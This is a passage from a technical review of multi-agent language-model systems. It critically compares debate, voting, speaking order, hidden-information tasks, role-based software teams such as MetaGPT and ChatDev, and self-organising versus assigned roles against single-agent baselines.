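H is the share of questions that the majority vote gets wrong even though some agent has the right answer, and R is how often debate recovers that answer. N is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is how often debate finds it anyway. V is the share that the vote gets right, and L is how often debate then changes the answer to a wrong one. Debate therefore helps little when the agents all make the same mistake or when the vote is nearly always right.

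In their tests, debate did not help agents built on Qwen2.5-3B, but it did help agents built on the newer Qwen3-4B. With similar amounts of computation, the newer agents averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions when they debated, compared with 71.6% for a vote among twenty independent answers. Most of that gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%, so the result is weak evidence for debate in general.

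Other work tries to increase H or R directly. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, generate more first answers than they need and start the debate from the most varied ones. They also have agents state their confidence from 0 to 10, and train them to report it accurately and to take account of one another's. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read, so that their private judgement leans towards the truth. Both papers report that such training breaks the martingale. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that a separate theory by Hu and colleagues (2025) already allowed for this, because in it one answer that fits the truth closely can improve the next round. The two theories differ on whether agents can recognise a good answer, an ability that varies with the model and its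 training.

### Who speaks, in what order, and with what record

In the standard debate, all agents speak at once. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frameworks*, varied the order of speaking and three other choices: whether an instructor governs the discussion, which agents take part, and how much of the earlier discussion they see. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and each held a different piece of the evidence.

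In one task, the agents predicted whether a hospital patient had died, gone to a care facility, gone home with support, or gone home without it. One agent read the summary of the hospital stay, and the others read about surgery, test results, medication or social history. In the other task, the agents checked a factual claim. Each agent had one sentence of evidence, and only a few of the sentences were relevant. The table gives accuracy and the average total of input and output tokens per question for seven of the nine combinations tested.

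| Discussion rule | Patients: accuracy | Patients: tokens | Claims: accuracy | Claims: tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once, full record of last round | 50.7% | 27,800 | 49.3% | 30,100 |
| Fixed order, full record of last round | 57.8% | 7,300 | 70.4% | 14,500 |
| Random order, full record of last round | 45.2% | 10,700 | 68.8% | 16,700 |
| Fixed order, each agent also keeps a summary | 59.8% | 18,100 | 84.4% | 17,700 |
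| Agents choose when to speak and to whom, with own summaries | 50.8% | 406,800 | 86.4% | 36,200 |
| Instructor, all at once | 46.2% | 15,500 | 86.9% | 2,600 |
| Instructor, fixed order | 58.8% | 5,700 | 85.4% | 3,300 |

On the patient task, a fixed speaking order beat a random one by 12.6 points, perhaps because it let a well-informed agent speak early. Summaries mattered more for checking claims, where most of what the agents said was irrelevant and a full record kept all of it. Letting agents decide when to speak and whom to address worked well on claims, but on patients it used about 70 times as many tokens as an instructor with a fixed order and produced a worse result.

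Wang and colleagues recommend the instructor, a lead agent that chose the speakers, summarised the discussion, decided when to stop and gave the final answer. This arrangement gave the best balance of accuracy and cost, and it adds a static role to the fixed rules. The instructor always had all four powers in the experiment, so the savings can't be credited to any one of them.

None of the nine combinations beat the best-placed agent working alone. On the patient task, the agent with the summary of the hospital stay scored 60.8% alone, while a vote among all the agents without discussion scored 47.2%. On claims, an agent with relevant evidence scored 88.7%. In practice, the designer may not know in advance which agent will be best placed.

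### When one agent holds the deciding fact

Social psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong choice and the facts that point to the right one are divided among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a test made up of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a town across a bridge and another through a tunnel are ready to receive people, and that a hill has a blocked footpath and a school with little privacy. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. No single fact is enough to decide,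 but together they rule out both towns and leave the hill, which still has a usable road.

Across 15 models, agents averaged 30.1% after discussing their separate facts, while single agents that had all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1%. The agents didn't know that their information differed, which may make the task harder than one where colleagues know one another's specialities.

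Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its Claude models for its August 2026 report. Groups of four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property. Each model had 400 runs, and a run succeeded if the right option won a majority. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded in 17% to 36% of runs, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, the right option would get at least three votes in 31% of runs, so most of these groups did either worse than chance or only a little better.

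Anthropic concludes that performance rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Mythos 5's results suggest that a strong enough model can overcome much of the problem under an ordinary discussion rule, but the large gap between it and the models below it gives little reason to expect steady improvement from one model to the next.

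Majority voting works against an agent that alone knows a deciding fact, partly because the fact may never come up. If each of four agents has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of being mentioned, while a fact known to only one has a 30% chance. Li and colleagues observed weaker models agreeing on the popular option before the deciding facts had appeared.

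The second is that the informed agent may give way. In the model with the counters, suppose it holds nine counters out of ten for the right option, while the other three agents hold two out of ten each. After one exchange, its expected belief in the right option falls from 90% to 75%, while the others' rises only from 20% to 25%. The group's average remains 37.5%, and further rounds pull the informed agent towards it. The rule counts the informed agent's answer as one opinion among four, although the other three rest on the same shared facts and aren't independent evidence.

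Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, found that teams of agents underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between views when they should have deferred to the expert, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also makes it harder for a malicious member to mislead the team.

### Rules that bring out the evidence

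Longer discussions don't reliably help. On three HiddenBench tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 10.8% with five rounds, 23.3% with fifteen and 13.3% with twenty. Adding agents didn't help either. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks.

Li and colleagues then changed what the agents had to say, using 18 of the tasks:

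| Rule | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row indicates that the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. Once the facts were shared, the agents could combine them and make the right choice. But the rule must force agents to disclose the facts. Accuracy on the three earlier tasks reached only 46.7% when Li and colleagues merely instructed GPT-4.1 agents to share everything.

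Revealing everything is easy when each agent has a few sentences, but impractical when each has read thousands of pages. The "exchange, then decide" rule requires less. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Each agent still judges which facts matter, but it can't simply agree with the others.

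A rule that requires disagreement but not facts is less dependable. Making one of four agents an adversary raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the tasks tested.

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed speaking order with rules that respond to the discussion. After each message, agents report how likely they think each option is, and a controller decides whether to challenge the leading option, clarify a disagreement or ask for new evidence. It sends challenges to the agent that disagrees most and evidence requests to the agent that has spoken least. On HiddenBench, the best controller averaged 83% over twelve models, compared with 26% for fixed turns. That controller used simple thresholds and did slightly better than one run by a language model. Removing the step that draws out the quietest agent reduced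 performance the most.

The comparison is probably not exact. The controlled groups' scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests they come from 45 of the 65 tasks, while the scores for fixed turns appear to cover all 65. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it may try every possible intervention before choosing one. The final decision is still a vote, so the improvement comes from what the agents learn before voting.

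All these rules depend on the agent with the unusual fact telling the truth. Anthropic also tested how well agents detect a lying source, and warns that making them more or less trusting would fix one failure, ignoring an honest agent or believing a liar, but worsen the other. It gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, whereas a debate rule that counts every answer equally can do neither.

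## Static roles: software built by agents with job titles

Voting and debate rules usually treat agents as interchangeable, while static roles give them different jobs before the run begins. Two systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, modeled their roles on those in a software company. Researchers still use both as standard examples, though they are obsolete as software tools. Models of the time struggled to turn a written request into a working program in one step, and developers divided the work among several agents partly to compensate for this weakness.

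### One request through MetaGPT

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated company with five employees. All of them run on the same language model, but each has its own name, job description, goal and constraints. Some also have tools. For example, the product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code.

| Agent | Works from | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
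| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document with goals, user stories, competing products and a list of requirements |
| Architect | The requirements document | A system design with a list of files, data structures, interfaces and a diagram of how the parts call one another |
| Project manager | The system design | A task list, with one task for each code file |
| Engineer | The tasks, design and requirements | The code |
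| Tester | The code | Unit tests, which check small parts of the program |

The agents exchange these documents instead of holding conversations. Each agent publishes its work to a message pool that all the agents can read, and subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. It starts work only when it has received every document it depends on. The architect, for instance, waits for the requirements document and mostly ignores what the tester writes. Hong and colleagues wanted to keep information from being distorted as it passes between agents, and to avoid idle chatter, such as an architect asking the product manager about lunch.

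MetaGPT therefore combines static roles with a fixed order of work. The engineer also follows a fixed rule for checking code. It runs the program, compares any errors with the requirements and the design, and tries up to three times to repair the code. Each agent decides what goes into its document, but not when to work or whom to work with.

The paper's demonstration starts with a request for a Python program that lets the user draw an image. But the product manager's document describes a colour meter, which displays the red, green and blue values of the point under the mouse. The architect designs a package called "color_meter" and, under the heading for anything unclear, writes that the requirement is clear. The engineer writes a button for picking a colour, and the tester writes tests for that button. The demonstration ends with a screenshot of a drawing program, so Hong and colleagues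 may have printed documents from two different runs. If the documents come from one run, everyone after the product manager worked on the wrong product, and none of them had the job of checking it against the user's request.

The tester's file contains a smaller mistake. The tester commented out the line that imports the engineer's code and suggested moving that code to color_picker.py, where the engineer had already put it. Without the import, the printed tests cannot access the code they are supposed to check.

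### ChatDev's chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses similar job titles but has the agents talk to each other. The work passes through three phases (design, coding and testing), which contain five subtasks in all. Two agents handle each subtask. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions until they agree, two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or they reach ten rounds. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, so later agents don't have to read the whole discussion.

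Another ChatDev rule requires the agent proposing solutions to ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. This lets the pair clarify a vague instruction, which MetaGPT's documents give agents no way to do. But a programmer can question only the reviewer it is working with, not the agents who settled the design in an earlier phase.

*Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, notes that an agent's role may also change from one phase to the next. It lists seven roles, including a chief executive and a chief technology officer who work out the design together.

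Each paper ranks its own system above the other. Hong and colleagues had people score programs from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless), and on seven tasks MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Qian's team used GPT-3.5 and their own collection of tasks, whereas the MetaGPT team mostly used the stronger GPT-4. These results don't show whether it is better to hand over work through documents or conversations.

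### What the roles added

Hong and colleagues tested the value of MetaGPT's roles by running two tasks with different sets of agents. The tester took no part.

| Agents | Cost | Lines of code | Manual corrections needed | Score (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer alone | $0.92 | 83 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer, product manager | $1.06 | 112 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | $1.20 | 143 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
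| Engineer, product manager, project manager | $1.25 | 205 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| All four | $1.39 | 191 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Expanding to the full team turned a program that didn't work into a flawless one and cost about 50% more. The roles also seem to depend on one another. Adding the architect raised the score by half a point without a project manager and by two points with one. Hong and colleagues write that additional roles consistently improved both the score and the number of corrections, but adding the project manager to the engineer and product manager left the score at 2.0. The comparison used only two tasks, so no single row is very reliable.

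A more serious problem is that every added role also added a document. The experiment has no baseline in which a single agent, without job titles, writes the requirements, design, task list and code in turn, so the improvement may have come from planning before coding rather than from using separate agents.

Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks. With GPT-4, it solved 85.9%, compared with the 67% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 alone. When they ran GPT-4 themselves, however, it solved 72.4%, and 81.2% once a program extracted the code properly from its replies. They report that letting the engineer run its code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without that rule it would have solved about 81.7%, practically the same as GPT-4 alone with proper extraction. By this rough comparison, the rule about running code, rather than the roles,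 accounts for almost all of the gain on this test.

HumanEval gives roles little chance to help, because each task asks for a single function and leaves little work to divide. On the larger programs, running the code raised the score only from 3.67 to 3.75, but it reduced the manual corrections per program from 2.25 to 0.83. The product manager may also be more useful on larger programs, since its job is to supply details missing from the request. On five of these tasks, requests averaging 13 words led to programs that scored 3.8, almost as high as the 4.0 for requests three times as long.

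### Where the teams fail

Giving agents job titles, like giving them other static roles, means assuming that the work divides the way the titles do, that every agent keeps to its role and that each hand-off contains what the next agent needs. MetaGPT's developers acknowledge one case where the work didn't divide that way. Their simulated company could not fully handle user interfaces, partly because it had no agent for them.

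Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on these assumptions in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which covers seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Expert annotators read 150 records of runs, described what had gone wrong and grouped the descriptions into types, rather than starting from a list of expected failures. They then labelled some of the same records independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model used the definitions to label the full collection of 1,642 runs.

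Their fourteen types of failure fall into three groups:

- System design accounts for about 44% of the failures. Agents disobey the task or their role, repeat finished steps, lose track of the conversation or don't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32%. Agents fail to ask for clarification, wander off the task, withhold or ignore information, or act against their own reasoning.
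- Verification accounts for about 24%. Agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all.

These figures are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures. They replace the 42%, 37% and 21% from an earlier version of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the earlier figures.

The first group of failures was large, but little of it came from agents straying from their roles. Disobeying a role made up only 1.5% of the failures, compared with 15.7% for repeating steps and 12.4% for not knowing when to stop. The assumption that agents keep to their roles therefore holds up fairly well, but the roles often failed to make clear when an agent's work was finished.

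Hand-offs are harder to judge. Withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures, but annotators can only apply that label if they notice that one agent knew something another needed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures in runs where agents reached a wrong answer after several rounds of deliberation. It leaves out successful runs, so it can't show how often agents communicate just as badly and still succeed.

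Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, which solved only 25.0% of their 32 programming tasks. Better role descriptions raised this to 34.4%, and a changed workflow to 40.6%. The code had originally moved through the phases once, but in the new workflow it went back for further work until the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a limit on rounds.

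ChatDev completed 8 tasks originally, 11 with the new role descriptions and 13 with the new workflow, but it failed at most of the tasks in every case. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. If they are real, the workflow's fixed rule about when to stop helped somewhat more than the better role descriptions did.

### A fault in the role and a fault in the model

One of the problems Cemri and colleagues fixed was in ChatDev's role descriptions. The chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints in the user's request. The new descriptions allowed only the senior agent, in this case the chief executive, to end a conversation. In the terms of Gaia, the design method from the 1990s, the original role lacked a properly defined permission, which the designers could add without changing the language model.

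Better-written roles would not prevent other failures. AgentVerse, another multi-agent framework, begins by asking a model to recruit a set number of experts and list them in a prescribed format. *MASLab* (2025) ran it with Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, and found that on two of three sets of questions, more than half of the failures were format errors, which stopped the system before it could produce a final answer. To fix these errors, the designer needs a more capable model or a program that accepts replies that don't follow the format exactly.

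Researchers can separate the two kinds of fault by changing either the role descriptions or the model and keeping the other the same. Hong and colleagues changed the model in MetaGPT and compared the results on five tasks. With identical roles, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model trained for programming. The gap of 2.4 points between the best and the worst must therefore come from the models, or from how well each suited prompts that the designers had probably written with GPT-4 in mind.

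### Does a job title make an agent better at the job?

A role can help by dividing the work, so that one agent writes a design and another checks the code, or by telling the model that it is an expert, which can make it better at its part. Evidence from Qian and colleagues seems to favour the second explanation. When they removed the roles from all the agents' prompts, ChatDev's quality score fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop in their tests. Removing the rule about asking for details lowered it only to 0.3094.

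The score multiplies three measures: the share of programs without unfinished placeholder code, the share that run, and how closely the code matches the request. Most of the drop came from the share that run, which fell from 88% to 58%, while the share without placeholders hardly changed.

But the text they removed contained more than job titles. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote programs that worked only from the command line. A reviewer's role included looking carefully for bugs, and without it the reviewer's comments became too general to be much use. These are instructions about the work that an agent could follow without a title.

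Tests of persona prompts, which tell a model who it is, isolate the effect of a job title better. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions. Overall, the models did no better with a role than without one. Some roles helped in some settings, but the effect of any one role was largely random, which makes it hard to choose a good one in advance.

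Job titles affect what models write. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 different wordings of "a helpful assistant", because any change to a prompt can alter the answer. Across seven models and five sets of questions, changing the persona affected the answers more than changing the wording did. Some questions were about beliefs and values, where an answer can change without becoming better or worse.

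*Principled Personas* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. Across a range of tasks, expert personas often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally reduced it. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently made models perform worse, including the largest ones. MetaGPT's profiles give every agent a name, and this evidence suggests they might work better without one.

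These tests used single models, mostly answering questions, so they don't rule out that a title is more useful in a team. For example, calling an agent a reviewer might make it more willing to criticise another agent's code. But an expert title is at best an unreliable way to improve an agent's work. A stronger reason to use roles is that they specify what an agent should pay attention to, what it may decide and what it must hand over, though the designer can specify these without a job title.

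### Adding agents to the same roles

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested how adding engineers to a team of agents affects its cost. The title refers to Brooks's book on software projects, in which he argued that extra programmers can make a project slower. In the study, teams of 1 to 32 agents worked on eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The roles were a product manager, a system architect, a project manager and full-stack engineers, who write both the visible pages and the server behind them.

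Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents (six for a ticket-booking system), then rose. Wu and colleagues call this lowest point the empirical optimum and attribute the later rise to growing coordination overhead.

That does not make eight the best size for a team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes 64,000 tokens of work however many agents share it, that briefing each agent takes 2,000, and that coordinating n agents takes 1,000 × n². The tokens per agent are then

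64,000/n + 2,000 + 1,000 × n,

which is lowest at n = 8. A single agent uses 67,000 tokens in total. Eight agents use 18,000 each, or 144,000 in total, more than twice as many for the same job. The average falls at first only because more agents share the fixed part of the work. In the experiment, too, the total kept rising with the size of the team. Eight agents might still be worth the money if they produced better software or finished sooner, but Wu and colleagues did not report quality or time for each team size.

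Wu and colleagues did measure both for their own design, the Surgical Team Model, named after an arrangement in Brooks's book. A lead agent divides the job among specialists, passes on the results they need and assembles the product. The specialists contact one another directly only when their tasks require it. Wu and colleagues tested this team on five web applications and compared it with MetaGPT and with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline. The table shows the averages.

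| Comparison | System | Required functions completed | Model calls | Tokens | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With MetaGPT | Surgical team | 84% | 10 | 7,637 | 136 s |
| | MetaGPT | 51% | 15 | 1,896 | 24 s |
| With Claude Code | Surgical team | 85.7% | 7.6 | 7,437 | 215 s |
| | Claude Code | 82.0% | 7.6 | 7,280 | 160 s |

The large advantage over MetaGPT is doubtful. MetaGPT used about 126 tokens per call here, including the text it read, which is far too few for the documents its agents are supposed to write. In the 2023 experiments, it used between 24,000 and 32,000 tokens per program. The version in this comparison must have done much less work, so its 51% result is not good evidence against its roles.

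The advantage over Claude Code is small compared with how much the surgical team's own results varied. On an application for borrowing equipment, the team completed 78% of the functions in one comparison and 100% in the other. Most of the difference in time came from one application, which took the team 463 seconds and Claude Code 225. On the other four, the averages were 152 and 143 seconds. All the systems ran on moonshot-v1-8k, a model that can take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the results may not carry over to stronger models. The lead agent with specialists did about as well as one agent and used about as many tokens, so these results show no clear benefit from dividing the work into roles.

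Job titles also divide the work too coarsely for larger teams. With 32 agents and four job titles, at least eight agents must share a title, and "engineer" doesn't specify which file each of them should write. Either a lead agent has to divide the work again within the role, as in the surgical team or the long coding runs that separate planners from workers, or the agents have to choose their own parts.

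## Assigned roles against self-chosen roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared assigned and self-chosen roles in more than 20,000 runs, using eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Dochkina concludes that designers should give agents a mission, a protocol for working together and a capable model, and let them work out their own roles. A language model can be an architect on one task and an analyst on the next without the retraining a person would need, so Dochkina regards fixed roles as a human limitation that designers have copied unnecessarily.

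### Who picks the role, and what each agent sees

The four main protocols differ in who decides the roles and in what an agent knows when it starts work.

| Protocol | Who decides the roles | What an agent sees first | Model calls for N agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | A lead agent, afresh for each task | The role and phase it has to carry out | N + 1 |
| Sequential | Each agent, in a fixed order | The finished work of every agent before it | N |
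| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the others intend to do | 2N |
| Shared | Each agent, all at the same time | The roles agents took on earlier tasks | N |

One type of task was planning a company's move to a "zero-trust" network, which checks every user and device on each request. Under Coordinator, the lead agent might tell one agent to list the company's systems and another to write the access rules. They write at the same time, so the rules may leave out a system on the list. Under Sequential, the agent writing the rules has already read the list, and an agent late in the order may decide nothing is missing and skip the task. Under Broadcast, two agents that both announce they will write the rules may both switch to something else. Under Shared, both may write the rules, because neither knows what the other is currently doing.

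A separate language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria: accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

Dochkina first ran a pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The tasks either had several dependent phases or involved parties with conflicting interests. Sequential scored 0.724, Coordinator 0.640, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. A later comparison used sixteen agents on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only the multi-phase tasks. Sequential scored 0.875, 14% higher than Coordinator's 0.767. That is 14.0 marks out of 16 against 12.3, or a little under half a mark more on each criterion. Two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, also scored about 12% higher with Sequential than with Coordinator. All three differences are unlikely to be due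 to chance (p < 0.001).

### Does the lead come from choosing roles?

Sequential differs from Coordinator in at least two ways. Its agents choose their own roles, and they see finished work before they start. The pilot scores can be arranged to separate the two:

| | Agents don't see finished work | Agents see finished work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lead agent assigns the roles | 0.640 (Coordinator) | Not tested |
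| Agents choose their roles | 0.510 (Broadcast), 0.503 (Shared) | 0.724 (Sequential) |

In the left column, agents that chose their roles did worse than agents that were assigned them. In the bottom row, seeing finished work was associated with a gain of more than 0.2. If the two effects added up, a team with assigned roles that could also see finished work would score about 0.86, well above Sequential. They probably don't, because a lead agent already prevents some of the duplicated work that agents avoid by reading what others have done. Even so, the pilot gives no reason to think that choosing roles helped.

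MetaGPT and ChatDev belong in the empty cell, since their agents have assigned roles and build on what earlier agents finished. Their roles are also static, whereas Coordinator's lead agent assigns new roles for every task. None of the four protocols uses static roles, so Sequential outperforming Coordinator doesn't show that static roles are a mistake.

Dochkina compared fixed and free roles directly, in teams of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 with fixed roles. With free roles, Claude scored 0.594, a gain of 3.5%, and GLM-5 scored 0.519, a loss of 9.6%. Claude's gain is about a third of a mark out of 16, and GLM-5's loss is nearly a whole mark. Dochkina reports no significance test for either, and a difference as small as Claude's could easily be noise.

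The GLM-5 results are the most informative because the same model improved by 12.2% when it moved from Coordinator to Sequential. GLM-5 does worse when it picks its own role, so that freedom is unlikely to explain the improvement. Seeing finished work is the better explanation, and Dochkina's account of why Sequential works also relies on it. Finished work gives the next agent something settled to build on, whereas intentions may change, old records may not fit the new task, and a lead agent's plan may be poor.

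Dochkina also infers that agents reinvent their specialities for each task, because eight agents produced 5,006 different role names over the experiment. But different names don't imply different work. "API security reviewer" and "security analyst for APIs" would count as two roles, and a model that varies its phrasing will produce thousands of names whatever work its agents do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider field, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes roles and interaction protocols as "crucial scaffolding" where agents would not coordinate well by themselves, because a role specifies what an agent should contribute. Dochkina's results conflict with this less than the title *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* suggests. The Shared protocol, which gave agents the most freedom, scored lowest in the pilot, and the best protocol kept a fixed rule about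 who works when.

### A capability threshold from two models

Dochkina proposes that models organise themselves well above a capability threshold and need a fixed structure below it, which would explain why Claude gained from free roles and GLM-5 lost. An agent above the threshold can judge its own competence, reason through several steps and follow the protocol precisely. As a sign that Claude agents can judge their own competence, Dochkina notes that they voluntarily sat out 8.6% of the time, compared with only 0.8% for GLM-5 agents.

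Choosing a role well plausibly takes some ability, since an agent has to see what the task needs, what others will do and what it can add. But testing only one model on each side of a supposed capability threshold can't locate the threshold. It also can't show that capability explains the difference between Claude and GLM-5, since they also differ in training, style and perhaps how well the prompts suited them.

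Other results in the experiment don't fit the idea well. Sequential's lead in the pilot came from runs with GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a strong model. Dochkina writes that models below the threshold abstain too often and leave parts of the task undone, but GLM-5, the model that did worse with free roles, hardly abstained.

The ranking of models also changed with the set-up. In teams of 32 with a designed structure and fixed roles, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Dochkina takes Claude's 0.875 under Sequential as a sign that strong models benefit most from freedom, but the team size and the mix of tasks also changed. When Dochkina compared free and fixed roles directly, the benefit of free roles for Claude was 3.5%. A proper test would run many models of graded ability on the same tasks, with both fixed and free roles, and check whether the benefit changes sign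 at a consistent level of ability.

### What the scores can't settle

All the quality scores come from language models. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer long answers and plans to have people rate 50 to 100 of the tasks. This bias could particularly favour Sequential, where later agents can extend earlier work and tie it together, making the result longer and tidier. Human readers might also prefer such results, but nobody has checked. The judge also changed from GPT-4o in the pilot to GPT-5.4 in the later runs, so the rise from 0.724 to 0.875 doesn't measure how much a stronger model adds.

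Dochkina generated the tasks artificially, and no test suite can show that a plan for a fictional company is wrong, so a convincing plan with a serious mistake might score well. On the hardest tasks, where the parties' interests conflict, the best Sequential team scored only 0.629.

The results for very large teams come from the easiest tasks, which take three to five steps in a single field. Quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, and about 45% of the agents in the largest teams did nothing. Scores were so close to the maximum that extra agents could hardly improve them. The idle agents did little harm, but these tasks did not test whether 256 agents could organise themselves on a job that needed them all.

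Sequential would also be slow at that size. Each agent waits for all the agents before it and reads everything they wrote. The agents in a team of 16 read 120 finished contributions in total, while those in a team of 256 would read 32,640 if no agent abstained. Dochkina suggests letting agents work in batches, so that the members of a batch write in parallel and read only what earlier batches finished. This would save time but bring back some of the duplication within each batch.

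The most important omission is a single-agent baseline. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* recommends that developers compare any team with its best member working alone, and this comparison matters more for Sequential than for the other protocols. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for making such comparisons fair, defines a thread as a series of model calls in which each call reads only the task and the earlier outputs in that series. A Sequential team that runs on one model is a single thread, which *PACE* counts as one agent thinking for longer. Sixteen agents that each read the draft so far and add what is missing do almost the same thing as one agent asked sixteen times to improve its own draft.

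Whether a team appears to help often depends on the baseline. In nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one quick answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues (2025) included the missing baseline in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A single agent competed with four kinds of team:

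- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs, without a vote.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out work and checks the results over several rounds.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the other agents exchange messages.

The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the six task sets and the relative change with three kinds of team.

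| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, centralised teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent, and independent teams did 1.7% better. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for this set and 20 for software repair, so individual results on either set can be off by about 20 percentage points.

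The records of individual runs suggest that the results vary so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. Teams helped when agents could work on parts of a task separately, whoever assigned the parts. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the only necessary work. In financial analysis, however, one agent could read the news and regulatory decisions while another read company filings and a third studied operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and covered each less thoroughly.

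Across all six task sets, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and decentralised teams 47.7%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Having a lead agent therefore made little difference on average. Dochkina's Coordinator may have done badly partly because it planned once and never saw the results, whereas the lead agents in this experiment could check the work and ask for more.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams on the web task. For all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak lead agent did better than weak workers under a strong one. The workers' ability mattered more than the lead agent's on this task, although Dochkina argues that one agent's judgement limits a centralised team.

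### Turns, errors and budgets

Teams needed many more turns than a single agent. A single agent averaged 7.2, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the growth with

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

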